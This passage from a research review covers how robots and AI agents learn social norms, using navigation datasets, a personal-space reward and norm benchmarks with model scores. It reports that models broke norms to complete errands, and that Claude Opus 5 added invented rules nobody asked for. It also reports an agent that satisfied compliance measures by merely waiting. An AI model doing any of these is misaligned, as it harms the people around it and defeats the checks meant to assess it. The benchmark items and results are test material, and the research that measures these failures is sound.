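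One widely used planner with no social rules stayed within 1 m of the human path in over 80% of cases. Three planners with added rules about people did no better. In roughly 5% of cases, the planners were more than 3 m from the human path. Raj and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and found that many called for social reasoning. In one, the robot needed to approach a queue carefully and expect the people in it to make room.

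This suggests that an hour of demonstrations contains only a few minutes that could teach a robot much about norms. But the 80% figure overstates how well the planner behaves, because paths up to a meter apart count as a match, and a meter is a large difference in a corridor. If the demonstrator passes 1.2 m from someone and the planner passes 0.4 m from them on the same side, the paths are 0.8 m apart and still match. The measure also doesn't account for timing, so a robot that pushes past someone in a doorway can score the same as one that waits for them to come through.

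A mismatch between paths doesn't always mean that one is inconsiderate, either. Karnan and colleagues trained a program to use ten seconds of driving to identify which of two SCAND demonstrators was in control, and it was right 74% of the time. Both demonstrators were trying to be considerate, so some of the differences between paths are just personal style.

Raj and colleagues also trained a policy to copy the demonstrators. It beat the ordinary planner on SCAND but did much worse in new scenes they staged in a laboratory. So they built a robot that uses the ordinary planner by default and switches to the copying policy when a classifier predicts the planner will stray from what a person would do. This resembles the Pac-Man orchestrator, except that the robot returns to the ordinary planner whenever it gets too close to an obstacle.

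The researchers tested the design on two robots, each in three situations, with ten people rating each combination. The switching robot had the highest average rating in four of the six combinations and was close to the highest in the other two. The copying policy alone sometimes got lost or nearly hit someone, and the researchers had to intervene.

### Putting personal space into the reward

If recordings of walking contain so few useful moments, a builder could instead measure what makes people uncomfortable. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, took a formula for personal space that psychologists had fitted to behavioral experiments and put it into the reward of a reinforcement learning agent. The discomfort between the agent and a person is:

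discomfort = I_agent × I_person / (10.18 × d²), up to a maximum of 1

Here d is the distance between them. Each I has one part that applies only in the direction someone is facing, one that is the same in every direction, and one that depends on the shape of the body. Doubling the distance cuts the discomfort to a quarter. With the published values, an agent directly in front of someone causes about 40% more discomfort than one the same distance behind them.

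Discomfort from several people adds up, so walking between two people who face each other is about 40% worse than walking between two who stand back to back. This discourages the agent from cutting through a conversation, although it cannot recognize one. It would treat two strangers who happened to face each other the same way.

The agent moves in steps of 45 cm. It loses 1 point for each step and earns up to 1 point for progress toward the goal, so a step straight toward the goal scores 0 and a step sideways scores −1. The program also subtracts the discomfort multiplied by a trade-off weight of 0.5. At a weight of 0 the agent walked straight to its goal, and at 2 it made needlessly wide detours. Training took only 10,000 steps because the formula already supplied the norm.

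Kou and colleagues tested the paths on 30 students and staff in virtual reality. Each participant stood in a scene, alone or with two virtual people, while an agent walked past along a path from one of three methods. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 5 after each of 150 trials. RLSLM's paths averaged 4.21, which was 1.12 points higher than paths from the better of the other two methods.

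The difference is large, but both other methods were rule-based and more than a decade old, and one was designed mainly to prevent collisions. The study did not include a method that learns from recordings, such as Kretzschmar and colleagues' model. Everyone except the agent stood still, so the results provide little evidence about passing people who are walking or deciding when to wait.

A second experiment shows more clearly what the formula contributes. In 42 scenes where a person stood on the agent's direct route, the agent crossed in front of them 5 times. When Kou and colleagues removed the part of the formula that depends on which way people face, the agent did so 23 times.

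RLSLM avoids the main weakness of demonstrations because its formula covers situations that people rarely encounter. But researchers must run experiments first, and the resulting numbers may hold only for people like the participants.

### From one country to another

Sorokowska and colleagues (2017) asked people in 42 countries how much personal space they preferred, and Marpally and colleagues report that the answers differed significantly by country, age and gender. A robot that always kept the same distance from people would therefore seem pushy to some and standoffish to others, even within one country.

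Marpally and colleagues also used overhead cameras at their own sites to measure how people walked. People mostly passed on the right in the United States and Germany. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, but this pattern was less clear, especially in narrow corridors. In open spaces, the distance people kept in front of them was similar everywhere. At sites with both open areas and corridors, people left less room at their sides in the corridors.

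Culture is hard to separate from place in these data. Seven of the eight sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum, where visitors stroll and stop to look at things. The researchers caution against attributing differences in side clearance to culture, since the corridors may have differed in width.

A robot trained in one place and used in another will probably make its most obvious mistakes when choosing which side to pass people on. Karnan and colleagues warn that the SCAND dataset may reflect Austin habits such as keeping right. In Singapore, where people tend to keep left, a robot with that habit would often move to the same side as the person coming toward it. The convention is easy to reverse if it is a separate penalty, as in Chen and colleagues' method, but a policy that only copies demonstrators would need new demonstrations.

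Predictions of pedestrians' movements can also be less accurate on new data. Marpally and colleagues tested five programs that forecast where pedestrians will be 4.8 seconds later. The programs' best guesses were off by an average of about 0.5 m on the older recordings used to develop them, and about 1.2 m for moving pedestrians in ACME. Differences in crowding and layout could explain much of the increase, and the researchers did not test a robot from one country in another.

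### Should a robot walk like a person?

Even a robot that moved exactly like local pedestrians might annoy them. Nguyen and colleagues say that whether robots should navigate as people do is often debated, and Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that copying human strategies is not always desirable.

There are good reasons to expect people to hold robots to different standards than other pedestrians. A person in a hurry can squeeze past with a glance and an apology, but a robot has no face to read, and people may feel that its errand matters less than theirs. In the money-sharing experiment described earlier, people judged the same division less appropriate when a language model made it than when a person did. They may well also judge cutting across a queue less appropriate when a robot does it.

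People may also expect different behavior from different robots. Raj and colleagues ran the same ordinary planner on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. At an intersection, people rated the wheeled robot 3.98 out of 5 and the legged one 2.72. The researchers suspect that a legged robot looks unnatural if it doesn't sidestep as a person would. The two robots were on different campuses with different participants, so this is only weak evidence. In ACME, operators of a 40 cm tall robot dog used the warning "Attention, robot here" in a wider range of situations than operators of a 1.33 m tall robot, probably because people are more likely to overlook the dog.

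None of these navigation studies compared a robot with a person doing the same thing. Kou and colleagues' virtual reality setup would make this comparison easy, since a virtual person could follow the same paths in one trial as a virtual robot in the next. If the ratings differed, recordings of pedestrians would be the wrong thing for the robot to imitate, however accurately it learned from them.

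Builders can also ask people to demonstrate how they want a robot to move. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) had people push on a robot's touch-sensitive shell to show how it should pass them. Kretzschmar and colleagues' model can learn from someone steering the robot by remote control. The person being passed is a better judge of how the robot should pass than the person steering it, but frail care home residents may not be able to push a robot away.

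Recordings of pedestrians would still be useful for predicting what people will do, which the robot needs to know however it is meant to behave. Kretzschmar and colleagues use one model both to predict people's movements and to choose the robot's path, but a builder could separate the two tasks. The robot could then predict that a nurse will squeeze past a wheelchair in a doorway, but wait its turn rather than do the same.

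## Testing whether an agent learned the norm

How closely a robot matches recorded demonstrations is a poor test of whether it has learned a norm, though it is easy to measure because the recordings already exist. For example, a robot that waits its turn at a doorway will score badly if the nurses in the recordings squeeze past.

Suppose the builder compares the robot with the staff at 1,000 recorded moments, and people in conversation block the way at only 20 of them. A robot that walks through every conversation but copies the staff everywhere else matches them 98% of the time. A second robot goes around every conversation and differs from the staff only at the linen cupboard, where it turns right and they turn left out of habit. If 50 of the recorded moments are turns at the cupboard, this robot matches the staff 95% of the time, so the worse robot gets the better score. The comparison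 also gives no information about a floor where nobody has recorded the staff.

### Learning an arbitrary norm

*NormGym* introduces a stricter test, in which an agent joins a simulated community and has to work out its hidden norm. The test uses 50 norms as arbitrary as the silly rules described earlier, so that a language model can't succeed by recalling ordinary manners from its training data.

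| Family | Number of norms | What they restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent may go | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may act | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | How agents line up at a counter | The queue runs two steps back, two steps right, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

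The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. It has goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait. It can break the norm, but if it does, it is marked with a red X for one step and loses 20 points, twice what it earns for completing a goal. It can also see this mark on other agents, one of which ignores the norm and so provides violations to observe. After each step, a language model playing the newcomer outputs its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

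During the test, the model can no longer revise its statement of the norm. For each norm, it does three new runs in the café and three in a place it has not seen, such as a library or a post office. The researchers arranged the runs so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A run is a "joint success" only if the agent completes both of its goals without any violations.

| Newcomer | Goals completed, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place |
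|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempts | 100% | 88% | 88% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed about five sixths of its failures in the café, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it.

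The human score shows that people can learn these norms, but it overstates how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm, and the researchers reported only the best result for each. If every person had a 40% chance of succeeding, at least one of four would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

### What the models learned from

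GPT-5.6 Sol rated how close each stated belief was to the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then leveled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and getting marked for it. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

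The models missed a lot of evidence by neglecting what other agents did. In NormGym every violation draws a mark, so a single unmarked move disproves any rule against it. On the road, the lack of a reaction is only weak evidence that no rule was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group, and it kept this false belief through 173 moves that contradicted it. It revised the belief only after getting a mark itself. A care robot that learned only from reactions to its own violations would have to walk through people's conversations before it learned not to.

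The models also invented rules. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% just repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Joint success doesn't penalize such inventions unless they keep the agent from finishing, so a builder should read the stated beliefs as well. (These ratings and counts depend on a language model's judgment. Thirty people agreed with about 70% of its ratings of beliefs, but they had seen each rating and the reason for it first.)

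Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms helped only a little when it was tested on the other 17. The most successful version was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 runs out of 51. Its accuracy at judging single moves rose from 53% to 84%, but it still barely changed its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might gain more.

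NormGym is simpler than a real community. The norm never changes, sanctions are public and immediate, and the neighbors follow scripts. Reprimands in a care home are rarer and vaguer, which would make learning harder. But real norms usually make more sense than a rule to move only on even-numbered turns, so a model could use its general knowledge to guess them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since, so the scores may understate what the best agents can do now.

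### Norms a model may already know

Most other tests use familiar norms, and models can do very well when they only have to recognize one. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 98.75% of questions about five norms when the situation was described in text and 92.5% when it was shown in pictures.

Choosing what to do is harder. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a first-person view. In one video, someone's boot is stuck in the mud, and the model has to choose what the person wearing the camera should do next. The correct answer is to get onto dry ground and let the other person hold on, which balances helping against the risk of getting stuck too. A language model drafted the options, the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video,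 and at least two people checked each remaining question.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9%, compared with 92.4% for people. More than 70% of the models' errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% from misreading the video.

A multiple-choice test still presents the model with an explicit choice and lists the options. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) removed this help by giving models an ordinary errand in a simulated home or street, such as reaching a trash bin across the road, without mentioning any norm. In all 550 scenarios, the agent could reach its goal whether it followed or broke a norm, and the relevant evidence, such as a crosswalk, was in view. They then repeated each scenario with a vague reminder ("Please follow traffic rules") and with the exact rule.

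| What the models were told | Obeyed the norm | Obeyed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the errand | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The errand and a vague reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The errand and the exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

When given only the errand, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal 67.4% of the time on average, usually by breaking the norm. None of them ever washed a plate after eating from it or put a mop back after using it. This may be partly because a run ended as soon as the model judged its errand complete, which makes it easy to miss duties that come afterward.

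The models evidently knew many of these norms but didn't notice that they applied. Describing the relevant parts of the scene to Gemini 3 Pro, without stating any rule, raised its compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms from a large database instead raised compliance only to 24.5%.

NormAct therefore tests whether an agent applies the norms it already knows, while NormGym tests whether it can learn new ones. A care robot needs both abilities. It should knock on bedroom doors without a reminder, and it can learn only in the home that the chair by the window belongs to one resident.

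### A procedure for builders

These experiments suggest six checks for a robot that is supposed to have learned a norm.

| Check | In the care home | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Count a trip as a success only if the robot does its job and breaks no norm | Lunch arrives and the robot interrupts nobody | The robot ignores the norm, or obeys it by standing still |
| Repeat the test after telling the robot the norm | Someone gives it the rule about conversations in words | The robot can't follow the norm even when it knows it |
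| Add an irrelevant habit | Everyone turns left at the linen cupboard, and then a cart blocks the way left | The robot copies whatever people do |
| Change the setting | The robot works on another floor with longer detours | The robot has memorized places or routes |
| Include cases where common and approved conduct differ | Most staff take the dining-room shortcut and residents object | The robot mistakes what is common for what people accept |
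| Have several groups rate the result | Staff, residents and visitors rate the same trips separately | The norm suits only some of the people it affects |

Separate averages for the job and the norm don't show how often an agent succeeds at both in the same run. If a robot delivers 60% of its meals and obeys the norm on 60% of its trips, it may do both on anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. NormGym also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents, and their results show that a single score can mislead. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one agent completed every goal in the café but had a joint success rate of only 6.7%. With the penalties, it completed 10.7% of its goals, and in about a fifth of its runs it only waited, which would pass a test of compliance alone.

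Something similar happened in NormAct when a lost agent had to ask for directions. Telling models not to interrupt people raised compliance from 69% to 93%, but the share that both complied and asked someone fell from 56% to 43%.

The builder also needs to test the robot on enough trips. A robot that breaks a norm on one trip in ten would commit about four violations a day if it delivered forty lunches, but it has a 4% chance of completing 30 test trips without a violation (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

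Telling the robot the norm helps the builder decide what to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in NormGym once it knew the norm, so better learning would help it most. In NormAct, models that had the exact rule still failed about half the time. A robot that fails this way needs better planning or perception, and more demonstrations would do little to help it.

To check for imitation, the NormGym researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the background agents an unrelated habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on two that banned a particular door. In one of those cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way. Because the model had found these eight norms easy, a habit might mislead it more often on harder ones.

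Models can also copy an action that only makes sense for someone else. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the "none of the above" option in 543 EgoNormia questions with something another person in the video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that option 52% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 32%. When the new option came from an unrelated video, accuracy fell only to 63%. A builder should therefore include test scenes where a nurse does something the robot must not do, such as opening the medicine cabinet.

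Changing the setting matters most for agents that learn by trial and error. On norms about where agents may go, one of NormGym's reinforcement learning agents had a joint success rate of 44% in the café and 8% elsewhere, while Claude Opus 5 did equally well in both. Longer detours are also worth including, to show whether the robot has learned a penalty or a constraint.

NormGym can't show whether an agent confuses common conduct with approved conduct, because nearly all the background agents obey the norm. A builder could adapt it by having eight out of ten neighbors break the norm and get marked for it. To pass, an agent would then have to follow the marks instead of the majority. The builder should also test something rare that nobody minds, such as picking up litter, to see whether the agent refuses to do it just because it is unusual.

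Ratings from several groups are necessary because an answer key can be wrong or too narrow. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review EgoNormia's answers. The reviewers often disagreed with the answers, mainly because they gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For example, in a video of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer was to rake up the clippings, although the person was still mowing.

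Li and colleagues had annotators list several reasonable actions for each video instead. Even so, when three other people said what they would do in 30 of the videos, their answers averaged only 0.26 for similarity to the listed actions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Models asked for a single action scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on the full set of 190 videos. A low score can mean the agent did something sensible that nobody had listed, so these results don't show that the models have better manners than people.

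The raters should come from the place where the robot will work. Everyone who checked the answers in *EgoNormia* was from the United States. A language model is a poor substitute for local raters. In *NormViz* (2026), models judged whether behavior in a picture was acceptable in a named country. The best model scored 25.3% on the main measure, and no model scored above 45.3% even with extra help interpreting the pictures.

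The builder should also report each group's ratings separately. If 40 staff give the robot an average of 4.5 out of 5 and 10 residents give it an average of 2, the overall average is still 4, which hides the residents' dissatisfaction. The raters also have to include anyone the norm treats badly, such as residents who always get their lunch last.
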